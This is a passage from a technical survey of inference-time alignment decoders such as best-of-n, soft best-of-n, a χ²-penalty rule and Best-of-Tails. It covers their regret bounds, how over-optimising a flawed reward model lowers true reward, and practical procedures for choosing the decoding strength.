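No decoder can do better than that if C_max equals C, which happens when π* picks from a fixed set of correct answers in the reference model's proportions. But a tilted policy over normally distributed scores has a C of 2.7 at β = 1 and an infinite C_max, because the ratio keeps growing as the score rises.

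### A decoder with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues also propose a decoder, InferenceTimePessimism, that sets its strength separately from N. It aims at the policy with the highest value of

expected score under π − (1/β) · ½(C_π − 1).

The quantity ½(C_π − 1) is half the usual χ² divergence from the reference model, and it takes the place of the KL divergence in the tilted policy's objective. Huang and colleagues' own β is the reciprocal of the one used here. The solution is

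π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, β · (r̂(y) − λ)},

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. A response that scores below λ is never returned, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. *Best-of-Tails* describes this linear weighting as a more pessimistic strategy than the exponential one.

The penalty is pessimistic in a precise sense. The achieved reward of any policy is at least its expected score minus √(C_π · ε²), and √(C_π · ε²) is never more than C_π/(2β) + βε²/2, whatever the value of β. So

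achieved reward ≥ expected score − C_π/(2β) − βε²/2.

The χ² target maximises the right-hand side. It picks the policy with the best guaranteed reward, when the tilted policy in effect picks one with a good estimated reward. Comparing the target with π* on this measure gives

regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + C/(2β) + βε²/2.

C/(2β) is large when β is too small, because the decoder does too little to favor good responses, and βε²/2 is large when β is too large. At β = √(C/ε²), the three terms add up to 2√(C · ε²), which matches the limit for any decoder up to a constant factor. With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, β is about 316 and the regret is at most 0.063.

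A β of 316 is less extreme than it sounds because this β multiplies a linear weight, not an exponent. Any response's probability rises by at most a factor of β + 1, so the KL divergence stays below log 317, or about 5.8 nats.

The decoder samples from this target in three steps:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find λ so that the average of max{0, β · (r̂ − λ)} over the pool is one. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
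3. Go through N fresh draws in order. Accept each with probability max{0, β · (r̂ − λ)}/M, where M = β · (1 − λ) is the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted. If the decoder accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw.

For a pool of four with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and β = 10, the right λ is 0.55, because it gives weights of 3.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average one. M is 4.5, so a fresh draw scoring 0.9 has a 78% chance of acceptance and one scoring 0.6 has an 11% chance. Within the pool, these weights give the top two probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%. Exponential weights at β = 10 would give them 93.5% and 4.7%, with the rest going to the two lowest.

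The guarantee doesn't worsen with N because the target doesn't depend on N. More draws improve the estimate of λ and the chance of acceptance, and the output settles on a policy whose distance from the reference model is fixed by β. Huang and colleagues point out that the achieved reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

The decoder needs about β · log(β/ε²) draws, or 4,700 in the running example with constants set to one. As ε shrinks, the number of draws grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for best-of-n at its best N. Huang and colleagues prove that any decoder that reaches the limit needs at least about 1/ε draws.

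### Why exponential tilting can miss the guarantee

Huang and colleagues also report, citing earlier work by several of them, that the exponentially tilted policy can fail to meet this guarantee whatever the value of β. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose half the reference model's responses are worth 0 and half are worth 0.25. The reward model scores them all correctly, except for one response in a million that is worth 0 but scores 1, so ε² is one in a million. A policy that always returns a response worth 0.25 has a C of 2, so the χ² target with the recommended β has a regret of at most 2√(C · ε²), or 0.0028.

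The best exponential tilt, at β = 12, has a regret of 0.0155, more than five times the guarantee. A lower β returns too many of the ordinary worthless responses, and a higher β returns the overrated response too often. At β = 12, the overrated response's probability has already risen about 15,000-fold. The linear rule never returns the ordinary worthless responses, because they score below λ. Even at the recommended β of 1,414, it raises the overrated response's probability only about a thousandfold, and its regret is 0.0003. If the overrated response is a hundred times rarer, the best exponential tilt has a regret 18 times the guarantee.

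Exponential weights also make rejection sampling expensive. The number of draws can grow as e^β, against roughly β for the linear rule.

### How the χ² rule performed

Huang and colleagues compared the two decoders on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used four reward models and up to four language models per task, and generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt. The smallest reward model, OASST, had 1.4 billion parameters.

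On GSM8K with OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as N grew, while its scores kept rising. The accuracy of the χ² rule rose throughout, and its scores levelled off. The next table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy from the unsteered model, with up to 8,192 candidates. ARMO-RM, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, was the largest of the four reward models.

| Language model | OASST: χ² rule | OASST: best-of-n | ARMO-RM: χ² rule | ARMO-RM: best-of-n |
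|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

With the weak reward model, the χ² rule turned a loss into a small gain for every language model. With the strong reward model, best-of-n did better for every language model, and by ten points for Mistral-7B. Across all 44 combinations of task, language model and reward model, the χ² rule did better in 28, best-of-n did better in 15, and they tied in one. Many of these differences were smaller than the statistical error.

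The comparison also favours the χ² rule, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix best-of-n at N = 8,192, where over-optimisation is most likely. They found that the two methods performed similarly when N was tuned. The χ² rule's clearest advantage is therefore that it limits over-optimisation when N is untuned. It still needs a suitable β, although a range of values worked.

Huang and colleagues attribute the similar performance to the choice of tasks. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so C equals C_max for a policy that returns correct answers, and their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-n will be close to optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grading, such as those where the proof is graded as well as the final answer. Their one open-ended test, on 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, was too noisy to distinguish the two decoders'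 performance.

In a histogram of ARMO-RM's scores for one GSM8K problem, the highest score went to a right answer, so best-of-n was certain to succeed with enough candidates. A cautious decoder that avoids the top scores loses accuracy in such a case.

### Best-of-n under win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, accept the theorems but question the assumptions. They argue that outside tasks with right and wrong answers, nobody observes a numerical true reward, only which of two responses a person or a strong language model prefers. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, even though that scale has no effect on best-of-n.

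They therefore measure the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, the share of pairs of reference responses that it puts in the wrong order, counting a mismatched tie as half. They measure a decoder by its win rate, the chance that its response is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference model. A response's win rate is its true percentile, so moving from the 99th percentile to the top raises the win rate by only one percentage point, however much better the top response is.

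For coverage they use E_M, the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. If π* returns only the best tenth of responses, E_M is 0.5 at M = 5 and zero from M = 10 on. Regret now means the gap in win rate, and for best-of-n they prove that

regret ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

E_M falls as N grows because a larger pool can better approximate a more selective π*, but the other term rises because best-of-n can make each misordered response up to N times more common. Best-of-n therefore still over-optimises when N is too large.

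They also prove that any decoder can have a regret of about M · ε_pw + E_M, even when M is chosen to minimize this sum. A tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit, so no other decoder can have a substantially better worst case. It also uses close to the fewest possible draws, because even with a perfect reward model, matching a policy that makes some responses M times more common can take about M draws.

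To show that best-of-n is suboptimal, Huang and colleagues rely on small sets of extremely good responses that the reference model seldom produces. These responses have a large effect on average reward but barely change a win rate, so the conclusion here differs from theirs.

The win-rate bound is useful for comparing decoders, but it is too weak numerically to certify a particular N for the reward models in common use. A reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly has an ε_pw of 0.2. With constants set to one, the bound for that model passes 1, the largest possible regret, at N = 4. For a model that orders 99% of pairs correctly, the bound passes 1 at N = 22.

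### Choosing from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block also propose a decoder whose guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty equal to the largest possible reward times E_M, where E_M now compares the decoder with the reference model. The solution is to return a random response from the top 1/M of scores. In practice, the decoder draws N candidates and picks one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100.

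The decoder's regret in win rate is at most about E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N. With more candidates, the decoder estimates the cutoff more accurately but never becomes sharper. The KL divergence is log M, so choosing from the top tenth (M = 10) has a strength of 2.3 nats, the same as best-of-26.

This rule can also achieve higher reward than best-of-n. In the earlier invented example of generated programs, where only the top 1% of scores were misleading, 74% of the programs in the top tenth work. Best-of-n reaches 68% at its best N, because it always gives extra weight to the highest scores. But M must be chosen as carefully as N, because at M = 100 the decoder would return only programs from the misleading 1%. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where users don't need a guarantee that holds at every large N.

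They also prove that the χ² rule can be arbitrarily worse than this one on win rate, even when each uses its best setting. In one such case, 10% of the reference model's responses are good, with a true reward of 0.02, and 89.9% are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.01. Both groups have exact scores. The remaining 0.1% have a true reward of 0 but a score of 1.

Always returning a good response wins 95% of comparisons. Choosing from the top 10.1% of scores wins 94%, and best-of-40 wins 91%. The χ² rule wins at most half at any β. Its weights depend on the size of the scores, and good and ordinary responses differ in score by only 0.01, so any β large enough to separate them raises the weight of bad responses far more.

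This case doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee. The squared error is 0.001 and C is 10, so √(C · ε²) is 0.1, five times the highest true reward available. In true reward, the measure they use, a good response is worth only 0.01 more than an ordinary one, but the difference in win rate is half the scale.

### Which assumptions fit which task

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
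|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared gap between score and true reward | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Chance of beating a reference response |
| Coverage | C, an average ratio of probabilities | E_M, the probability above a cap of M |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen N | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
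| Rule whose guarantee holds as N grows | χ² rule | Random choice from the top 1/M |

A small error by one measure doesn't imply a small error by the other. If a reward model's scores are exactly double the true rewards, its pairwise error is zero but its squared error can be large. Tiny errors on responses of nearly equal quality can change their order, which can make the pairwise error large while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't limit regret in average reward, so their guarantee can't replace the one based on squared error.

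For mathematics problems with known answers and programs with unit tests, the choice makes little difference. The reward has only two levels, so win rate and average reward are the same measure up to scale, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

Win rate suits open-ended chat and writing, which are evaluated by comparing responses. It fits best when the opponent is the reference model. Many benchmarks use a stronger opponent, and Sriraman and Block extend their results to that case by assuming that the opponent produces no response more than L times as often as the reference model does. This multiplies the error term by L. If the opponent often writes answers that the reference model almost never would, L is so large that the guarantee is vacuous.

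Average reward is the better measure when the size of a failure matters, as with medical advice or code that handles money. A dangerous answer and a clumsy one can rank at nearly the same percentile, so tuning a decoder for win rate does little more to discourage the dangerous one. The squared-error guarantee accounts for the difference, but only if someone can quantify the harm and the reward model predicts that number.

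Both papers also assume that the decoder has no information about where the errors are, but it may have some. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a correctly specified pessimistic score strictly improves on best-of-n in a model where the true reward is a linear function of normally distributed features.

### Regret bounds for soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n already has separate settings for the pool and the strength, and Aminian and colleagues bound its regret relative to a policy that always returns a truly best response. They first replace the score and the true reward with their percentiles among the reference model's responses, so regret is again close to a loss in win rate.

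Their measure of error depends on the decoding strength:

ε_β = (1/β) · log E_ref[exp(β · (r* − r̂)²)].

Near β = 0 this is the mean squared error. As β grows, it gives more weight to the worst errors, and in the limit it becomes the largest squared error on any response, ε_∞. The increasing weight reflects how sharper decoding exposes rarer mistakes, although the formula treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low by the same amount.

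Let C_true be one divided by the reference probability of the truly best responses, and C_score the same for the top-scoring ones. The upper bound is

regret ≤ √ε_β · (√C_score + √C_true) + 2√(½ · log(1 + (C_score − 1)/N)) + log(C_true)/β.

The term with √ε_β accounts for errors in the score. The term with N accounts for the finite pool and vanishes as N grows. The last term accounts for soft decoding. For best-of-n, β is infinite, so the last term disappears and ε_∞ replaces ε_β. This bound stays finite as N grows, unlike √(N · ε²), but only because it depends on the worst error instead of the average one.

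A finite β has the tighter upper bound when

log(C_true) ≤ β · (√ε_∞ − √ε_β) · (√C_score + √C_true).

The left side is what soft decoding loses, and the right side is what it gains by being less exposed to the worst errors. The condition is easiest to meet when the largest error is much bigger than the typical one. If the scores are exact, the right side is zero and best-of-n has the better bound.

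Aminian and colleagues illustrate this with rewards of 0 or 1, a reference model that gives a best response 5% of the time, and 256 candidates. If the reward model is wrong about 5% of responses, the regret bound for soft best-of-n is lowest at β = 1.9, where it is 5.2, compared with 9.3 for best-of-n. But with rewards of 0 or 1, no decoder can have a regret above 1, so both bounds hold automatically and the comparison is no evidence that β = 1.9 achieves more reward. The assumptions are also strained, because if percentiles are spread exactly evenly, the single best response has a probability of zero, which makes C_true infinite.

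The lower bounds start from the chance of missing a best response. Let γ be the gap in true reward between the best responses and the next best, and p = 1/C_true. For best-of-n,

regret ≥ γ · (1 − p)^N − min{1, N · √ε_∞}.

The chance that none of the N draws is a best response is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.05, N = 32 and exact scores, the bound is 0.19γ. If the reward model misjudges even one response by 1/N or more, the bound is zero or negative, and therefore uninformative.

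The version for soft best-of-n replaces (1 − p)^N with the larger quantity

(1 − p)^N + N · [(1 − p) − (1 − p)^N]/[N + (e^β − 1)(N − 1)],

because a soft decoder can pass over a best response that is in its pool. The amount subtracted for errors is at most N · √ε_β/[1 + (N − 1)e^(−β)], which is smaller at low β. Aminian and colleagues call these lower bounds a safety guarantee, but a lower bound on regret only shows that a decoder can't do better than a certain level. Protection against doing worse has to come from the upper bound.

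Their experiments give more practical support for soft decoding. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset for exposing safety weaknesses, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the answers were. With the weak Beaver 7B reward model, best-of-n got worse at large N, and a moderate β reduced the decline. All the ratings in that test were between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weak model had little effect in either direction. In the same setting, the χ² rule performed about as well as soft best-of-n, which was easier to implement and tune.

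## Finding the best strength for a task

The best decoding strength for a particular task depends on how the reward model is wrong on that task. Worst-case guarantees can't identify that strength because they cover every task with the same average error. A simple mathematical model that can be solved exactly shows this dependence, and several published procedures estimate the best strength from data.

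### A judge with a biased target

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a model in which every response is a number. Each question has a correct number, and a generator draws k candidates around its own prediction. A judge scores each candidate by minus its squared distance from the judge's estimate of the correct number, and soft best-of-n uses these scores to pick one. The true reward is minus the squared distance from the correct number, so a lower squared error is better.

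The paper's generator predicts by Bayesian regression, and the posterior over its weights determines how much the candidates vary. The judge's score is a fixed function with no uncertainty, so the results don't show how to use a posterior over rewards.

With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-n becomes the tilted policy, and the best strength has a simple formula. The following is a new calculation. Suppose the candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct answer is 0, and the judge rewards closeness to Δ. At temperature T, which is 1/β, the judge multiplies the probability of y by exp(−(y − Δ)²/T). The result is another normal distribution, with mean 2Δ/(T + 2) and variance T/(T + 2). The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

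error = T/(T + 2) + 4Δ²/(T + 2)².

The first term is the remaining scatter, which sharper selection reduces. The second comes from the judge's bias, and sharper selection increases it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best T = 4Δ² − 2, if Δ² is above ½.

If Δ² is ½ or less, the best T is zero, which means always taking the response closest to Δ. Without any steering, the error is 1.

| Judge's bias Δ | Best T | Best β | Error at best T | Error at T = 0 | Steering does harm above |
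|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Never |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 2.25 | β = 0.40 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 4.00 | β = 0.17 |

Doubling the bias Δ from 1 to 2 cuts the best strength to a seventh and the largest possible gain from 0.25 to 0.06. When Δ² is above ½, the largest possible gain is 1/(4Δ²), so with a badly biased judge the gain is small even at the best strength.

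For such a judge, setting the strength too high also loses more of the gain than setting it too low. At Δ = 2, half the best β keeps 78% of the gain, twice the best β keeps only 40%, and 2.3 times the best β keeps none.

### Limited candidates and a biased generator

Best-of-n is the case T = 0 with a limited number of candidates. Applied to this example, Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large N gives

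error ≈ Δ² + (½ − Δ²)/(N² · φ(Δ)²),

where φ(Δ) is the height of the normal density at Δ. With a perfect judge the error is about π/N², so doubling N cuts it to a quarter. If Δ² is above ½, the second term is negative and the error rises towards Δ² as N grows, which means that some finite N is best. The same threshold therefore decides whether N needs a limit and whether β does.

For soft selection from k candidates, Halder and Pehlevan derive approximations that hold when β is small. For any reward model, their expansion gives

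achieved reward ≈ E₀[r*] + ((k − 1)/k) · β · Cov₀(r*, r̂) + ((k − 1)(k − 2)/(2k²)) · β² · Cov₀(r*, (r̂ − m)²),

where m is the average score and the subscript 0 means ordinary samples from the reference model. The first covariance is the slope at β = 0 from the earlier analysis. The second is negative when responses with unusual scores, high or low, tend to be worse. If the first is positive and the second negative, the curve peaks at

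β ≈ (k/(k − 2)) · Cov₀(r*, r̂) / (−Cov₀(r*, (r̂ − m)²)).

Anyone with labelled ordinary samples can compute this as a first guess. It also shows that a smaller pool allows a larger β, because a small pool already limits how far selection can go. But the guess can be far from the best value. With unlimited candidates in the example above, it gives T = 4Δ² + 4, which is 20 instead of 14 at Δ = 2, and 8 instead of 2 at Δ = 1. Both guesses are too soft, and the relative error is larger for the better judge.

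Halder and Pehlevan also find that the best judge is generally not the one whose target is the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 0, the generator's responses average −b, and the judge's target is Δ. After tilting at temperature T, the average response is (2Δ − bT)/(T + 2). A judge with Δ = 0 therefore closes only part of the gap, while one with Δ = bT/2 brings the average to zero. The best target is past the correct answer, on the side away from the generator's error, and is further past it when selection is softer. In their regression model, the generator falls short because its prior pulls its predictions towards zero. A distorted score can make up for soft decoding, as in the political example, where exaggerated values beat the user's true ones at a fixed β. A strength tuned for one judge may therefore be wrong for a more accurate replacement.

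The researchers looked for the same patterns on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 10. With a very short judging prompt, the error was lowest at a finite number of candidates and an intermediate temperature. A more detailed prompt for the same judge lowered the best temperature but barely changed the best number of candidates. One answer reached the correct result, 18, but included a line that multiplied 9 by 2 and got 20. The judge gave it 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one.

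The peaks in these curves can't have been high, since selection with the Mistral judge raised Llama's accuracy by only about one point. A reward model trained to check each step of a solution raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, and error kept falling with this model as the number of candidates grew. Halder and Pehlevan treat the experiments as qualitative support for the theory and don't use them to estimate its parameters.

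### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point directly. Its input is a set of responses from the reference model, each with a score and a true reward. It replaces each score with its percentile u, writes the slope of the achieved reward as a function of the decoder's setting, and finds where the slope is zero by a standard method such as bisection. The conditions are:

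- best-of-n: ∫ r*(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0
- soft best-of-n: Cov(r*, u) = 0 over the responses the decoder returns
- Best-of-Poisson: E[r*(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1))] = 0 over the responses the decoder returns

The first condition comes from differentiating the integral for V(N) in the discussion of score percentiles. For the invented program generator described there, the slope of V(N) is zero at N = 13.2, which rounds to 13, the best value.

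For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune exponentiates percentiles instead of raw scores, so the β it returns is correct only for a decoder that does the same. A zero slope can also mark a minimum instead of a maximum. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that there is at most one turning point, but the earlier counterexample showed that the theorem fails for some reward models. Calculating the whole curve from the same data takes almost no extra work and avoids both mistakes.

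The first test of the algorithm used 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. The score equalled the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n at its tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

A more realistic test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimisation appeared, an ordinary search over settings found the N or μ at which true reward peaked, and a well-chosen β let soft best-of-n reach that peak without the later decline. With too few candidates, no β could reach the peak. When a higher score always meant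 a lower true reward, the best β was zero.

HedgeTune mainly requires a true reward for every response in the calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every request. The tuned strength then reflects that judge or model, including any biases it has. HedgeTune also gives no margin of error, so a user can't tell a real peak from a chance one.

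### Choosing N from one label per prompt

The log of a deployed assistant typically contains one response to each prompt and one reaction to that response, such as a rating. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the achieved reward of best-of-n from such a log. The method needs extra samples from the same language model, but it doesn't need extra labels or the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

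For each logged prompt, the method draws a pool of further responses and scores them. Let F be the share of the model's responses that score below the logged one. If repeated responses are rare, best-of-n returns the logged response

w = N · F^(N−1)

times as often as the reference model does. Averaging w times the observed reward over all prompts estimates the achieved reward at N. The same pool serves every N up to its own size.

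That average is noisy, so the full method, BoN-DR, adds a model that predicts the true reward. For each prompt, BoN-DR averages the predicted reward of the best-of-n winner over all subsets of N responses in the pool, then adds w · (observed reward − predicted reward). This correction removes the predictor's bias on average, even when the predictor is bad. Accurate predictions reduce the noise because they keep the correction small, but bad predictions increase it.

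The effective number of labels falls quickly as N grows. At N = 8, a logged response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 7.5 and one at the median has a weight of 0.06. At N = 256, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 20 and one at the 90th has almost none. For n labels, the effective number is about 2n/N. With the paper's 3,973 labels, this formula gives 31 at N = 256, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25.

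They compare two ways of choosing N. One takes the N with the highest estimate. The other, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain over the unsteered model for every N at once. It then takes the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The next table shows the average change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, for four of their six combinations. Brackets show the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N did worse than no steering.

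| Language model and reward model | Always N = 256 | N with highest estimate | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.7 (0%) | +22.9 (0%) | +20.6 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.2 (0%) | +4.5 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.5 (100%) | −0.1 (53%) | −0.1 (12%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.5 (100%) | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |

With the strong Skywork reward model, the cautious rule lost about three points. With the weak OASST model and the two better language models, it prevented most of the harmful choices, but the harm rates were still 12% and 14%, above the intended maximum of 5%. The rule's guarantee holds only in the limit of many labels, and at N = 256 so few labels contribute to the estimate that the confidence intervals are too narrow. For Qwen with OASST, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 85% of the time. Allowing N up to 512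 raised the harm rates to 24% and 33%, so the protection depends partly on capping N.

Leaving out the predictor and using only the weighted rewards made Safe Improvement safer, with harm rates of 0% and 1% in the two difficult cases. But it also cut the gain for Gemma with Skywork to 16.2 points.

The predictor alone chose the N with the highest average gain in five of the six combinations. Its estimates of the achieved reward were clearly biased, but a biased curve can still peak at the best N. The predictor also had the advantage of 3,500 other labelled prompts from the same task. In a synthetic test where the predictor, like the score, overrated rare bad responses, it typically chose N = 256 and did worse than no steering in every repetition, while BoN-DR did no harm.

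### Calibrating the reference model and the reward together

Tuning β alone assumes that the reference model's own probabilities should keep their full weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tune both, with the target

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(β · r̂(y)).

The weight α is the reciprocal of a temperature applied to whole responses. The formula extends to any number of language models and reward models, each with its own weight, which can be negative. This combination is called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP).

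In practice, the decoder draws n candidates from the reference model and picks candidate y with probability proportional to exp((α − 1) · log π_ref(y) + β · r̂(y)). The exponent uses α − 1 instead of α because the candidates are already drawn from π_ref. To calibrate α and β, one generates candidates for about 200 prompts, finds the true reward of each candidate, and calculates the average true reward that the selection probabilities would give. This average changes smoothly with α and β, so gradient ascent can improve them without generating more candidates, but it needs each candidate's probability under the reference model.

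A test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, shows how the weights depend on the accuracy of the score. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% of questions correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial score that favoured the right answer at a rate they set. With a very accurate score, the best α was close to zero, so the decoder made almost no use of the reference model. The best α was larger with a moderately accurate score.

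Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions, the best β was zero if negative values weren't allowed. When they were allowed, the best β became negative and accuracy rose again, because a score that reliably picks wrong answers helps to rule them out. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino point out that HedgeTune is essentially the special case where α is fixed at 1 and β can't be negative.

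On GSM8K they combined scores from four small language models, using each model's average log-probability per token as its score. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the candidates, calibration gave a weight of 35 to Phi-3.5-mini, by far the most accurate of the four, and −9.4 to Gemma-3-1B, one of the two weakest. The combination generally did better than best-of-n with any single score or with the unweighted sum of the scores, and it improved more steadily as the number of candidates increased. When Phi-3.5-mini itself generated the candidates, every method gained only a little.

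After calibration corrected the relative weights, always taking the candidate with the highest combined score did even better on this task than sampling from the combination. Soft decoding helps when the highest scores are unreliable, so a better score can make it unnecessary.

If larger weights improve the result on every calibration prompt, the objective keeps rising as the weights grow, and they never converge. Subtracting a small penalty on the squared weights prevents this, but the size of the penalty then partly determines the decoding strength. A negative weight on a reward model also needs care, since it helps only if the score stays wrong in the same way. With 200 prompts, a weight slightly below zero may be due to chance, so setting it to zero is safer.

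### Adapting to each prompt without labels

A single β treats every prompt alike. *Best-of-Tails* proposes a decoder that adjusts its selection rule to each prompt using only the candidates' scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N. For each, calculate log((1 − r_next)/(1 − r)), where r_next is the score ranked just below the top K. The average is κ, a quantity known as the Hill estimate.
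3. Set q = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts.
4. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to [1 + (q − 1) · β · r̂]^(1/(q−1)).

When q is close to 1, the weight is the usual exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When q is 2, the weight rises linearly, as in InferenceTimePessimism, but without the cutoff that excludes low scores.

The paper calls a large κ a "heavy tail", which here means that many candidates score close to the maximum. The term had a different meaning in the discussion of reward errors. Suppose the top four of 16 candidates score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the fifth scores 0.60. Then κ is 1.28, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the decoder uses q = 1.93, which is nearly linear. If the top five score 0.62, 0.61, 0.605, 0.60 and 0.59, κ is 0.047 and q is 1.32.

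An upper bound on regret motivates this rule. When many scores are near the maximum, exponential weights move the decoder far from the reference model for little gain. When high scores are rare, linear weights hardly favour them, so the decoder misses most of the available gain. The bound takes the reward model's average error as given, and the formula for q is a heuristic that adjusts q in the direction the theory suggests.

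The tests covered GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. True reward fell at large N for best-of-n and soft best-of-n in several combinations of dataset and models, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than the linear rule and avoided the decline at large N. It did the same on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, where a second reward model supplied the true rewards.

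The decoder can't detect whether the high scores are accurate. In the invented program generator, changing the success rate of the top 1% from 20% to 80% changes none of the scores. Best-of-Tails would therefore treat the two reward models identically, although only one needs a low limit on N. Gui and colleagues found a similar problem in their tests, where the spread of the highest scores predicted failures worse than guessing.

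The estimate also depends on the zero point of the score scale, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. Adding 0.3 to all the scores in the second example above changes q from 1.32 to 1.66. The paper lists other limits. The Hill estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates and can be misleading when scores fall into separate clusters. Users still have to validate κ₀ and K and choose β.

### With a few hundred labels

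A label that applies to a whole question can provide many more true rewards than a label that applies to one response. With known answers to 300 mathematics questions, a program can check any number of responses to each, whereas 300 human ratings of individual responses provide only 300 true rewards.

1. Fix the generation temperature, the prompt format and the reward model first. A change to any of them can move the best strength.

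2. Put the scores on a standard scale if the decoder uses their size. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, divides scores by their typical spread within a candidate set, calculated once and then kept fixed. The spread was 4.5 times as large in one of its settings as in another, so the same raw β would have been 4.5 times as sharp there.

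3. Collect the true rewards. If checking is automatic, draw 64 responses to each question and check them all. If people must rate the responses, get one rating for each of 300 different prompts and draw an unlabelled pool for each.

4. Estimate the achieved reward over a range of strengths that includes no steering. With full labels, the formula for V(N) based on ranks covers best-of-n. For soft best-of-n, take random subsets of the size the decoder will use, and average the true rewards with the selection probabilities as weights. With one rating per prompt, use BoN-DR and stop at about N = 16, where 300 labels are worth about 36. At N = 64, they are worth about nine.

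5. Choose the lowest strength whose estimate is within the margin of error of the best. Then check that its gain over the unsteered model is clearly positive, and leave the model unsteered if it isn't. The preference for lower strength reflects the biased-judge example, where too much strength cost more than too little.

6. Choose on half the prompts and measure the gain on the other half, then swap, as Gui and colleagues do for their cap on N. With 150 prompts in each half, a success rate has a standard error of up to four points, so this check can catch a large loss but not the 1.5-point loss in the Qwen example.

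7. Add a weight for the reference model, or combine several scores, only if the simpler tuning leaves an obvious weakness and the true rewards cover every candidate. Each extra weight gives the calibration another way to fit chance patterns.

### With no labels

1. Look for a substitute for the true reward, such as a stronger language model or a slower reward model. If one is available, use it to label a few hundred prompts and follow the steps above. It should differ from the decoder's own reward model as much as possible, because the calibration can't detect a bias that they share.

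2. Otherwise, limit how far the decoder moves. About 1 nat is a cautious starting point, though this is a judgement that no theorem supports. Best-of-8 has a divergence of about 1.2 nats. With normally distributed scores, it already achieves 61% of the increase in average score that best-of-64 achieves at 3.2 nats.

3. For soft best-of-n, find the β that meets the limit. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for a trained policy by solving for a single number on held-out prompts, which need no labels. For a decoder, the estimate D from Phan and colleagues can supply the divergence at each β. If the scores are roughly normal, the answer for 1 nat will be near 1.4 divided by their standard deviation.

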